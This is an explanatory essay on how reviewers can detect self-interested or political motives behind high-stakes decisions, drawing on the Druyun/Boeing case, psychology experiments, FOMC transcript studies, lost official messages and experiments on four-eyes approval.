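# Detecting self-interested motives in high-stakes decision records and review processes

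## What it takes to show that a motive shaped a decision

People who make high-stakes decisions on behalf of others, such as whether to go to war, which firm gets a large contract or when to release an AI model, usually put their reasons on record, but the record sometimes leaves out a reason that influenced the decision. A self-interested reason is one that matters to the decision-maker personally (money, career, status, a rivalry) and not to the people the decision should serve. It is a political reason when it concerns winning or keeping office, or helping one's party. Governments, courts and companies have tried to expose such reasons through many methods, including minutes, second signatures, inspectors, lawsuits, public inquiries and statistics. Some of these methods now appear in the reviews that AI companies and governments are setting up for AI models. How well any of them works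 depends on what it would take to show that a motive shaped a decision, which is harder to define than it sounds.

In 2001 Darleen Druyun, a senior procurement official in the US Air Force, chose Boeing to modernise the cockpit electronics of the C-130 transport aircraft, a contract worth about $4 billion. Officially, Boeing won the contract in a competition on value. The year before, Boeing had hired her daughter and her daughter's future husband at Druyun's request. In April 2004 Druyun pleaded guilty to a conspiracy charge over a job she had later negotiated for herself at Boeing, but she still maintained that she had always acted in the government's interest. By her sentencing that October, she had accepted in a statement filed with the court that a sense of debt to Boeing had influenced her, and that an objective official might not have chosen the company.

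### Having an interest, thinking of it, acting on it

An accusation about motive can mean that the decision-maker had an interest, that the interest was on their mind, or that the decision would have been different without it. Each claim needs its own evidence. Boeing's payroll was enough to show that Druyun had an interest, because her daughter was on it. To show that the interest was on her mind, investigators needed her messages or her own word. No document could settle whether Boeing would have lost the contract if it had never hired her daughter, because that competition never took place, and Druyun herself confessed only that Boeing might have lost.

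Proving one claim also does not prove the next. Many people have an interest and never think of it, or think of it and set it aside, and some overcorrect so much that the interested party does worse than it should have. An interest also sometimes tips a choice without ever coming to mind, which is the subject of the experiments described below.

Many real cases involve mixed motives, where someone decides for both proper and self-interested reasons. For example, a president might order an air strike five weeks before an election, on the advice of the generals. If the president would have ordered the strike for military reasons alone, the election was not decisive, however much the president's aides talked about it. If the president would have refused without the election, the election was decisive, even if the military case was also necessary. The conclusion also depends on which decision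 is being examined, because the election may have determined the date of the strike without affecting the decision to strike.

A pretext is a stated reason that was not the real reason. A president who cites the generals' advice without ever having cared about it is giving a pretext, but if the advice was one of several real motives, the account is only incomplete. Exposing a pretext does not reveal the real reason. Officials sometimes hide a reason because it is selfish, and sometimes because it is secret, embarrassing or diplomatically awkward, so a false reason in the file is evidence of self-interest but not proof.

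### How far a finding should move an opinion

Since the evidence is nearly always partial, what matters about a finding is how much it should change an outsider's mind. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the finding if the self-interested reason was decisive, divided by its probability if the reason was not. Multiplying the odds before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it:

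odds after = odds before × P(finding | decisive) / P(finding | not decisive)

The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no actual review. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that a self-interested reason was decisive at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Reviewers find a trace of that reason, such as an email about the decision-maker's bonus, in 20% of cases where it was decisive and 2% of cases where it was not. A trace therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the odds to 30 to 7, or about 81%. A clean finding, meaning a reviewer's statement that no evidence of improper motive turned up, has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 98, or about 0.82, and lowers the probability from 30% to only about 26%.

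The same sum is easier to follow as a count of 1,000 decisions, with a second, stronger review that catches 80% of the real cases instead of 20%:

| Review and result | Reason decisive (300 cases) | Reason not decisive (700 cases) | Chance that it was decisive, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak review, trace | 60 | 14 | 81% |
| Weak review, clean finding | 240 | 686 | 26% |
| Strong review, trace | 240 | 14 | 94% |
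| Strong review, clean finding | 60 | 686 | 8% |

The two reviewers may report their clean findings in the same words, but one finding should barely change anyone's opinion while the other should nearly settle the matter. The difference depends entirely on the share of real cases that each review would have caught. Because a clean finding doesn't state that share, an outsider has to estimate it from which messages the reviewer could read, whose testimony was available, and how soon after the event the review took place.

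For a trace, the rate of false alarms matters just as much. Many jobs properly involve cost and revenue, so honest people write about money too. Suppose the weak review's trace turned up in 10% of innocent cases instead of 2%. The ratio would drop from 10 to 2, and the trace would raise the probability from 30% to only about 46%. Evidence that someone merely had an interest can be uninformative. If every executive at a company owns its shares, the shareholding is equally probable whether or not it swayed anyone, so the ratio is 1 and the probability should not change.

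Repeating a weak review adds little. A second clean finding would lower the 26% to about 22%, and only if the second reviewer's blind spots were independent of the first's. They rarely would be, because both reviewers read the same files and neither can find evidence that was never written down. The conclusion also depends heavily on the starting estimate. The trace that took the first outsider to 81% would take someone who began at 5% only to about 34%. Two people can therefore agree about every document and still reasonably disagree about the motive.

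### Motives that decision-makers do not recognise

A reviewer who finds nothing in the files can still ask the decision-maker. The answer may be a lie, and even an honest answer helps only if the decision-maker knows why they chose as they did.

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often do not know what influenced their decisions. In one of their studies, run as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When interviewers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

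In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some pairs were hidden prompts for a particular answer. Memorising "ocean-moon", for instance, made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it, which was probably true but did not explain the increase.

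The study also shows how hard it is to establish decisive influence in a single case, even in a controlled experiment. If 10% of students answer "Tide" without a prompt and 20% do with one, then about half of the prompted students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, and the data don't show which ones. The experiment proves that the prompt influenced the group, but the chance that it decided any one of those students' answers is only about even.

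Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by consulting a theory, mostly one they share with everybody else, about what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by observing their reasons directly. People can therefore also report influences that had no effect. When Nisbett and Wilson had students read a passage from a novel, with or without a graphic description of a baby's messy crib, the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. A confession of motive is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Druyun may have been right about how her sense of debt affected her judgement, or she may have accepted the most plausible story about a person in her position. As a defendant awaiting sentence, she also had reasons to be forthcoming.

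There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a critique in a social-theory journal, called their review of earlier research selective. It also argued that their data did not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that tell subjects what answer the experimenter expects. The stakes were also trivial. A shopper choosing between identical stockings has no real reason for the choice, while a minister or a chief executive may have spent months on the arguments.

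This result is difficult to apply to self-interest. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people accurately report what influenced them when the influence is noticeable and a plausible cause of what they did. A large bonus meets both conditions, so if decision-makers still fail to see its effect, poor introspection cannot be the whole explanation. Most likely, they find a respectable reason for the decision first.

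*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions, covering both gender and race, in which participants justified choices biased by an applicant's social group by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Suppose that one applicant has more schooling and the other has more experience. An employer who wants the first decides that schooling matters more for the job, but would have favored experience if the applicants' qualifications had been reversed. According to Norton and colleagues, this lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. An ordinary check of the paperwork won't catch it, because the chosen applicant does have more schooling and schooling is relevant. To detect it, a reviewer needs either a record of how much each criterion was to count, made before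 anyone knew the candidates, or enough decisions by the same person to see the weight given to each criterion change.

Those studies concerned favouritism towards a group. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, by the political theorist Spiekermann (2013), describes an experiment by the economist James Konow that is closer to financial self-interest. Participants stuffed ten letters each and earned credit at rates they knew the experimenter had set arbitrarily. The member of each pair with the higher rate then divided the joint earnings, and on average kept 59%. Afterwards, without warning, Konow asked these dividers to split money between two strangers in the same position as the original pair, with nothing to gain themselves. They still gave more, on average, to the stranger with the higher rate, while a control group who had never divided money for themselves split it evenly. Excluding dividers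 whose choices did not fit the theory, 39% showed the bias. Spiekermann allows that some of them may have identified with the stranger who resembled them. If the main reading is right, though, self-interest had changed what these people believed to be fair, and they held that belief even when they no longer stood to gain, so they could have sincerely defended their division under oath.

People can also protect a selfish choice by not finding out its consequences. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, built the standard experiment on this. In the basic version, participants could take $6 and leave an anonymous partner $1, or take $5 and leave the partner $5. About 74% chose the even split. In the second version, the participants' own payments stayed the same, but the partner's two payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so taking the $6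 could either cost the partner $4 or be best for both. Participants could click a button to find out which, for free. Some 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among participants who clicked and found that taking the $6 would hurt the partner, only 25% took it.

The result has held up reasonably well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment that controlled for other explanations. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies that used the same game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, avoided the information. However, the rate ranged from 16% to 73%, and some related experiments in other settings found no effect. Small changes in design also matter a great deal. In one study that Grossman and Hua cite, ignorance fell sharply when participants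 had to choose it actively, and further still when the information appeared by default. Some of the ignorance may be inattention. Spiekermann and a co-author have also defended a more charitable reading, that some participants sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they are unsure of the consequences.

The participant who did not click can truthfully say they did not know, which is a problem for anyone reviewing a real decision. An executive who never orders a test that might delay a product leaves no document showing that they received bad news and overrode it. The only trace, if any, is the missing test, and a reviewer will notice it only by asking what a person without the executive's interest would have wanted to know.

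The last experiment concerns an interest that nobody could overlook. Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016), in *Bribery*, had two participants compete for a prize while a third acted as referee and picked the winner. Both competitors could bribe the referee. When the referee could keep only the winner's bribe, bribes distorted the judgement. When the referee kept both bribes whoever won, the distortion went away. A referee who felt grateful for a gift would have favoured the giver under either rule, so the comparison points to greed rather than to a wish to return a favour. (Druyun spoke of indebtedness, which is closer to the explanation that this experiment tells against. A laboratory game among strangers is weak evidence about what someone feels towards her daughter's employer.)

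The direct test of decisive influence is to remove the interest and run the decision again. Gneezy and colleagues could do this, but a reviewer of one war or one contract cannot. The reviewer sees only the decision made with the interest present, and must infer what would have been decided without it from documents, from testimony (whose limits the earlier experiments expose), or from similar decisions by people who had nothing to gain.

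### Whether reviewers should look at motive at all

Given these obstacles, some would have reviewers judge decisions only on their merits. They argue that a contract can be sound even if the official who signed it wanted a job, and that good faith does not make a disastrous war any less disastrous. The people affected have a much greater stake in the quality of a decision than in the motives behind it. Inquiries into motive are also slow and speculative. They give opponents an easy accusation, since nearly every decision-maker has some interest that a critic can point to, and they lead officials to write less down. In their view, if reviewers can judge the merits, a verdict on motive adds nothing.

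This seems right, or nearly so, where outsiders can check the merits. If the rival bids are still on file, for example, someone who doesn't share the decision-maker's interest can score them again. The hiring studies add a qualification. A reviewer who asks only whether the chosen candidate meets the stated criteria will approve every case in which the decision-maker picked the criteria to fit that candidate, so a review of the merits has to cover the choice of criteria too.

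But outsiders cannot check many high-stakes decisions, at least not in time. The intelligence behind a military strike is secret. The case that an AI model is safe may depend on internal tests that only the company has seen, and on judgement about risks that no test measures. The public then has little to go on except that someone in a position to know judged the step acceptable, and how far it should trust that judgement depends on what motivated it.

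Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an outsider thinks a proposed step is as likely to be sound as unsound. A disinterested official would approve 90% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones, so that official's approval has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the outsider's confidence that the step is sound from 50% to 90%. Another official stands to gain from going ahead and would approve 95% of proposals of either kind. That official's approval has a ratio of 1, so the outsider's confidence stays at 50%. Learning of the second official's motive therefore gives the outsider reason to disregard the approval, but it does not show that the step was wrong.

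Motive also matters for future decisions, since the same person will usually make the next one under the same incentives, again using facts that outsiders have not seen. A reviewer who looks only at results may need to see several bad ones before noticing a pattern that a single well-documented motive would have revealed.

This reply doesn't justify investigating motive when the merits can be inspected. It also doesn't justify treating proof of a self-interested reason as proof that the decision was wrong, since the official who approves 95% of everything will approve most sound proposals along with the unsound ones. If a reviewer finds that self-interest was decisive, the sensible next step is for someone without that interest, and with access to the same secret material, to make the decision again.

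## Deliberation records: what is written down and what is left out

Most reviews of a past decision begin with its deliberation record, meaning the minutes, memos, messages, recordings or notes that people made while deciding. Unlike later testimony, this record was made before anyone knew how the decision would turn out. But the people whose motives are in question usually write it themselves or employ the person who does. A self-interested reason can be omitted at any stage between the conversation and the public file.

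### From the conversation to the public file

Information is first lost in the conversation itself, where participants choose what to say and the chair chooses who attends and what they discuss. Someone who wants a decision for career reasons will normally argue for it on other grounds, and may have come to believe in those grounds. If nobody mentions the career reasons in the conversation, no later stage can restore them.

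A note-taker, often a junior official who works for the people speaking, then writes down part of what they say. People read minutes mainly to learn what the meeting decided and who must act on it, so the note-taker has an innocent reason to leave out a remark about the election. A secretary turns the notes into draft minutes, grouping the arguments by topic and often removing the speakers' names. Without the names, a reader cannot connect an argument to the person who stood to gain from it.

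Participants next read the draft, ask for changes and approve it. This catches honest mistakes, but it also lets participants remove remarks they regret without leaving any sign of the removal in the approved version. Records staff then decide which versions to keep, and many organisations destroy notes and tapes once the minutes are final. Finally, lawyers and disclosure officers decide what outsiders may see, and when.

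When a fuller record survives, researchers can measure some of what the official one leaves out. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, publishes its votes, and near-verbatim transcripts of its meetings also exist. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used both to compare how members voted with what they had said. The official dissent rate was 7.5%, while the rate of disagreement in discussions of short-term interest rates was around 30%. A later count from the same data, limited to voting members, gives about 12% for the discussions, so the size of the gap depends on who is counted. Meade also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, in which justices dissented in 9% of official decisions but 40% of private conference votes. These figures measure disagreement rather than motives, but people have a similar reason to hide both, because either could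 affect how they look to outsiders.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The FOMC transcripts exist because staff at the Federal Reserve (the Fed) happened to keep them on file, as *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) recounts. From the mid-1970s, staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but first typed up a nearly verbatim text and kept a copy. Most members learned of these copies in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally applied the same rule to future meetings.

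Researchers can therefore compare how the same committee behaved when its members thought their words were private and when they expected the public to read them. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) makes this comparison for 1989 to 1997. It uses a dataset that coded whether each member's response at a meeting agreed with the interest rate proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Members were less likely to disagree with him aloud after 1993, even when adjusting for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts.

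Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give the raw counts from the same data for members with a vote, leaving out 1993 itself:

| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Spoke against Greenspan's proposal | 48 | 27 |
| of whom Washington governors | 17 | 5 |
| Voted against it | 35 | 13 |
| Spoke against it, then voted for it | 27 | 16 |

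Spoken disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. Votes against Greenspan fell even more steeply (fourth row). The Fed published votes in both periods, so the release of transcripts should not have affected them. Perhaps members agreed with him more in the later years. Meade and Stasavage tested for this and found no effect on votes after controlling for other influences, so their conclusion depends on those controls. Swank and colleagues add that interest-rate policy was, if anything, harder after 1993, with twice as many rate changes and some unpopular increases, which makes easy agreement a less likely explanation.

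Hansen and colleagues looked at how members spoke as well as whether they agreed. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used software that groups words that tend to occur together into topics. They analysed two parts of each meeting separately: a discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, and a discussion of interest rates, in which they respond to the chairman's proposal. After 1993, members had begun to deliver prepared speeches in the second part instead of arguing. The average member spoke 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers there, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

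Since other things also changed around 1993, Hansen and colleagues then compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. If reputation was the cause, newcomers should have reacted more, because outsiders knew less about their ability. When discussing the economy, newcomers cited more figures and covered more topics than veterans did, relative to each group's earlier habits, which suggests that they had prepared more. When discussing interest rates, they became more cautious. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, a newcomer cut back on questions by 52% of the earlier average, kept to fewer topics and became slightly less likely to voice dissent.

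Both effects, more preparation and more conformity, therefore seem to be real. Hansen and colleagues judge the preparation effect to be at least as strong as the conformity effect, because newcomers also gained influence over what their colleagues discussed next. There are some reasons for doubt. The Fed began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interjections, although that would not easily explain a difference between newcomers and veterans. In a placebo test that dated the change to October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose about as much as it did after the real change, though the rise was not statistically significant.

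The newest study complicates the case for secrecy. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) fitted a model of members' preferences, information and concern for reputation to deliberations from 1970 to 2008. They agree that publicity reduced dissent on average, but estimate that it made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall and in recessions, though less likely in booms. In their model, the overall improvement came mainly from members suppressing their own policy biases to look competent and impartial. These estimates depend on strong assumptions, including that every member is either an expert who always knows the right policy or a less informed person who wants to pass for one.

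If they are right, publicity can weaken an improper motive as well as hide it. When a transcript mentions no self-interest, a reader cannot easily tell whether the participants set their interests aside because the public would read it or only stopped mentioning them.

### Why real argument moves elsewhere

Greenspan told Congress in 1993 that publication would push members to talk one-on-one beforehand and use the meeting to announce settled positions. Swank and colleagues developed this prediction into a theory. In it, committee members are experts who want to make the right decision and also want outsiders to think them able. Able members see the right answer and the others guess, but nobody, including the members themselves, knows who is able.

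A simplified version with two members shows the incentive. Suppose half of all members are able, two able members always agree, and any other pair agrees half the time. An outsider who sees the two agree should raise their estimate of the chance that a given member is able from 50% to 60%, and one who sees them disagree should lower it to 33%. Both members therefore look better if they agree in public, whatever they think in private. When the public can watch the meeting, the members can protect their reputations by settling their differences beforehand in an unrecorded meeting.

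In this theory, a rule that opens the formal meeting achieves little if everyone attends the earlier one, since outsiders see only the rehearsed result. If some members miss it, the others may settle the matter with less information than the full committee would have had. In Fehrler and Hughes's model, from *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, less able members stick to their first opinion under full publicity, even when they have come to think it wrong, because outsiders can see a change of position between the discussion and the vote.

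There is some evidence that pre-meetings mattered at the Fed. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan at first visited governors individually before the committee met, and later shared his views at a Monday board meeting. Meyer found the Monday discussion a much truer exchange than the next day's prepared presentations. The regional bank presidents, who also sit on the committee, did not attend the Monday meeting. This account fits the counts above, in which spoken disagreement fell by 71% among governors but only 29% among presidents. However, the board's membership also changed during those years, as the Clinton administration appointed more academic economists. Hansen and colleagues doubt that pre-meetings explain their own findings, which became stronger when they looked at presidents alone.

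Even in private, people may leave a political reason unspoken. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2023) codes the reasons that each participant gave in the records of 268 FOMC meetings from 1966 to 1990. Explicit references to outside pressure were rare, and the President was not the most frequent source of it. In January 1972, President Nixon was pressing the chairman, Arthur Burns, for looser policy to help his re-election. Burns never put it that way to the committee. He opened the meeting by saying that he would soon have to account to Congress for the Fed's contribution to the President's economic programme, which both parties supported. Someone who read only the committee's record would see a remark about accountability, because the plain evidence of Nixon's pressure is in other sources, including the White House tapes.

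### Messages that disappear

Pre-meetings leave no record because nobody makes one. Written messages are harder to avoid, and organisations have found several ways of losing them.

Google set most internal chats to disappear after 24 hours unless an employee switched the history on. Even after it faced competition lawsuits, it let employees who had been told to preserve evidence decide which chats to keep. In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing a case brought by the game company Epic, found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve evidence. He later allowed the jury to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. In one surviving chat, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked to switch off the group's history.

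Google also advised its staff on what to write. In the government's case over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta described in August 2024 how the company had trained employees to avoid terms that might interest competition regulators, such as "market share", and how some had copied in lawyers so that messages would look legally protected. He criticised the company sharply but imposed no sanction, because he had already found against it on other evidence. Judge Leonie Brinkema responded similarly in April 2025, in a case about online advertising.

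If a company deletes everybody's chats after a day, a gap in the record is almost no evidence about any one decision, because honest and dishonest employees lose the same messages. It is better evidence when an employee turns off the chat history just as the conversation becomes sensitive, though the subject may be sensitive for a legitimate reason. Advice to avoid certain words is harder for a reviewer to correct for, because it changes the messages that survive. If employees have been trained to avoid the phrase "market share", a search for it in their files will find little, whatever they were thinking.

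Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry could not obtain some of the WhatsApp messages of senior politicians. Boris Johnson, prime minister during the pandemic, could not supply about 5,000 messages from the first half of 2020. He denied deleting them, and technical experts said someone might have reset the phone. Rishi Sunak, then the finance minister, said he had changed phones several times without backing up his messages. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, acknowledged deleting hers. She said that this followed official policy and that anything important had gone into the government's formal record.

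Nicola Sturgeon's chief of staff, Liz Lloyd, kept copies of their messages, which survived even though Sturgeon had deleted her own. In one from the autumn of 2020, Lloyd proposed giving the UK government a deadline to answer on wage support during lockdowns, and called the idea purely political. The message is clear evidence that an adviser had a political reason for proposing a negotiating tactic, but it does not show that politics decided Scotland's public-health rules.

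The Pentagon inspector general's report of December 2025 also relied on another participant's copy. In March that year the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had sent details of imminent air strikes in Yemen to a group on Signal, a private messaging app, that mistakenly included the editor of *The Atlantic*. The inspector general concluded that Hegseth had not followed the rules on secure communication and record-keeping. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The Pentagon's copy of the chat was incomplete because messages had automatically deleted before anyone preserved them, so the inspector general used the version that *The Atlantic* had published.

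The inspector general was not investigating why the administration ordered the strikes on the Houthis, but the published chat touches on politics. Hegseth wrote that few people knew who the Houthis were, so the public message should focus on President Biden's failure and Iran's funding. This is weak evidence about why the administration ordered the strikes, because officials plan how to present a strike whatever their reasons for ordering it.

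In the Scottish and American cases, someone the deleter did not control had a copy. Google's setting was more thorough because it deleted a conversation for everyone at once.

### Whether disclosure laws chill the record

Officials often argue that freedom-of-information laws, which let the public request government documents, make them write less down. Research on this "chilling effect" has found much less evidence of it than one would expect from the Fed studies. For a 2010 study of the UK's law, Robert Hazell and colleagues at University College London interviewed officials across central government and found little evidence that the law had made records worse. Where records had deteriorated, officials tended to blame email, time pressure and a more informal style of government. In 2012, a parliamentary committee reviewing the law heard strong claims of a chilling effect from senior figures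 but could not conclude with any certainty that one existed.

The two bodies of research may both be right. After 1993, FOMC members knew that the Fed would publish nearly every word under their names, whereas British officials know only that somebody might ask for a document and that the government might lawfully refuse. The weaker threat could well have a weaker effect. The methods also differ. Hansen and colleagues compared what members said before and after 1993, while the British research relied heavily on officials' accounts of their own habits. People are poor at noticing what influences them, and officials who had deliberately avoided leaving records would have been reluctant to admit it. The British findings are evidence against a large and general effect, but they don't rule out avoidance in the few cases where someone has a motive to hide.

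The chilling effect is the main justification for deliberative-process privilege, which lets US government agencies withhold documents they wrote in the process of reaching a decision, such as a draft or a memo recommending one option. The theory is that officials will advise more frankly if they do not expect outsiders to read the advice. The privilege generally does not cover purely factual material, and agencies cannot use it to refuse a public request for documents that are at least 25 years old.

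The privilege very likely covers a document that records a self-interested reason, since people discuss their reasons before they decide. Judges can order disclosure when a litigant's need is strong enough, and a federal appeals court held in 1998 that the privilege does not apply when the government's intent is the issue in the lawsuit. But a challenger often needs some evidence of a bad motive already to use these exceptions, and the best evidence may be in the documents the agency is withholding. Private companies have no equivalent right, but they can protect confidential legal advice, which explains why a Google employee might add a lawyer to an ordinary business conversation.

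### What automatic transcription changes

Software that transcribes and summarises meetings removes a long-standing obstacle to keeping a full record, the cost of paying someone to write it. The UK government has built its own tool, Minute, which local councils were trying out in 2025. If an organisation keeps the raw transcript, a reviewer can compare it with the approved minutes and see what the participants took out. Few bodies apart from the FOMC have made that comparison possible.

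The summary alone is less useful for this purpose. A tool that extracts decisions and action points will omit an aside about a bonus because it is neither, and a human note-taker would innocently do the same. Transcripts also contain errors. Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper speech-recognition system and found, in a study published in 2024, that about 1% of its transcriptions included phrases or whole sentences nobody had spoken. Newer systems may do better, but a reviewer who finds an incriminating sentence still needs to check it against the audio.

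Some people may not realise that a transcript exists. A lawsuit filed in California in August 2025 accuses Otter.ai, which makes transcription software, of recording conversations without the consent of everyone taking part. Unnoticed transcription would put speakers in the position of FOMC members before 1993, and their words might be correspondingly candid. Once they know, the Fed's experience suggests that they will prepare more, question each other less and save delicate matters for a corridor or a phone call. An organisation can limit this by requiring a reason whenever someone switches the recorder off, which at least gives a reviewer the time of the gap and the names of those present. (When an AI system writes the recommendation as well as the minutes, reviewers face a separate difficulty.)

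### Which records contain motives

In the cases that have become public, self-interested and political reasons have turned up mostly in private or informal records, such as Lloyd's messages, the White House tapes, and the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which emerged in a lawsuit. People write more freely to a trusted colleague or to themselves than in a file that their successors will read, and no one else has to approve what they write in a diary.

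Official records sometimes contain political reasons, especially when those present see nothing wrong with them. The minutes of a Scottish cabinet meeting in June 2020 record an agreement to consider restarting work on independence, using arguments based on the experience of the pandemic. The ministers' party existed to win independence, so they had little reason to keep this out of the minutes. Minutes are much less likely to include a reason that the participants consider shameful, such as a job offer or a personal grudge.

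The pattern partly reflects how people search. Investigators usually obtain private messages when they already suspect something, while official minutes accumulate without anyone reading them for motives. Nobody has examined a random sample of officials' phones to see how often self-interest appears there. Howes and colleagues come closest to a systematic count in official records. Explicit pressure was rare in the 25 years of closed meetings they studied, which suggests that a reviewer learns very little from finding nothing in the minutes.

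## Requiring a second person to approve

Reviewers mostly use records after a decision has taken effect. A second sign-off is meant to stop a bad decision earlier by requiring another person's approval. Banks use this "four-eyes principle" for large payments, Britain uses it for surveillance warrants, and OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint deployment safety board to approve OpenAI's new models. The method is appealing because the second signer can look at a proposal and decline it without having to prove a motive.

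### How much a second signature adds

Suppose, for illustration, that any one signer would block a self-interested decision half the time. With one signer, 50% of such decisions go through. With two signers who judge independently, 25% do. But two people who work in the same building, read the same briefing and answer to the same boss will tend to miss the same cases. If r is the correlation between their decisions (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always agree), the share that gets past both is:

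P(both approve) = 25% + 25% × r

This is a special case of p² + r × p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one signer approves.

| Correlation r | Self-interested decisions that pass both signers | Share of the first signer's mistakes that the second blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

If each signer alone would block 50% of bad decisions and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second signer stops only one in five of the bad decisions that the first lets through. This also assumes that each signer tries as hard as they would alone. If each relies on the other and blocks only 30%, the two together let 49% through even when their errors are uncorrelated, about the same as the 50% that one careful signer would let through.

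The second signer's independence matters most. A second signer who shares the first one's bonus, employer or party has much the same reason to approve. One who sees only the file that the first signer prepared will miss whatever that person left out. One whom the organisation can overrule, replace or punish for refusing may sign despite having spotted the problem.

Requiring a second sign-off could prevent many self-interested decisions without exposing any of them. Even a good second signer reveals little about motive, because a signature records approval but not a reason. If the signer refuses, the proposal stops, and the file probably contains a remark about a weak case. There is no file if an official expects a refusal and never makes the proposal.

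### When both signers stand to gain

Transparency International, the OECD and other organisations had recommended measures such as the four-eyes principle against corruption. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle on 192 participants in Munich. One player, the client, could send an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then choose whether to do the client a favour. The favour gave the client 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The public's loss fell on either four other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who did the favour could hope for more bribes.

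In half the sessions, two officials had to decide jointly. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they never agreed, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal by refusing to agree to it.

Single officials completed the corrupt deal in 25% of cases. Pairs completed it in 47% of cases when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If each official in a pair had independently had the same 25% chance of agreeing, only about 6% of deals would have gone through.

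The veto failed because the honest official usually gave way. Among pairs receiving the full bribe, the two officials initially disagreed about the favour in 32% of transactions, and 73% of those disagreements ended in the corrupt deal. Among pairs splitting the bribe, the figures were 39% and 53%.

The messages help explain this. Schikora sorted them into 132 statements, 74 of them arguments for some way of earning more from the client. Only 16 mentioned the harm to others, and 11 of those also argued for profit. When someone raised the harm, a profit argument followed more than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those exchanges ended in the corrupt deal. A few officials argued for refusing a small bribe so that the client would offer more next time, so a refusal is not always a sign of honesty. Pairs turned down small bribes slightly more often than single officials did, but accepted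 large ones much more often.

The experiment had only 28 pairs of officials, and nobody risked being caught. More importantly, the second official took money from the same client. The experiment is good evidence against adding a second person with the same interest and letting the two discuss the decision, but it didn't test a second signer who gains nothing.

Other experiments on joint corruption have produced conflicting results. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the two decision-makers on the briber's side. They found no effect when the game was played once, but fewer bribes when it was repeated. Schikora's game was also repeated, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference. Perhaps two people find it easier to talk each other out of paying a bribe than out of receiving one, but neither experiment tested that.

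Sharing a decision may also make each person feel less responsible for it. In *Easier Together*, Verbel (2024) compared two games with identical payoffs, in which an official could gain 20 units and give another participant 20, at a cost of 40 to a third. In one game the official could take the money directly, while in the other the participant who stood to benefit first had to offer a bribe. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to act corruptly when the other participant had offered a bribe, though the final choice was theirs in both games. Verbel attributes the difference to shared responsibility. If that is right, requiring a second signature could make both signers less careful.

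Lying shows a similar pattern. In *Corrupt Collaboration*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had one person roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported a number too. If the two numbers matched, each person earned that number in euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Honest pairs would have matched in 16.7% of rounds, but the 20 pairs in the main version reported matches in 81.5%. Another 36 participants, who played both roles alone, reported matches in 54.9%.

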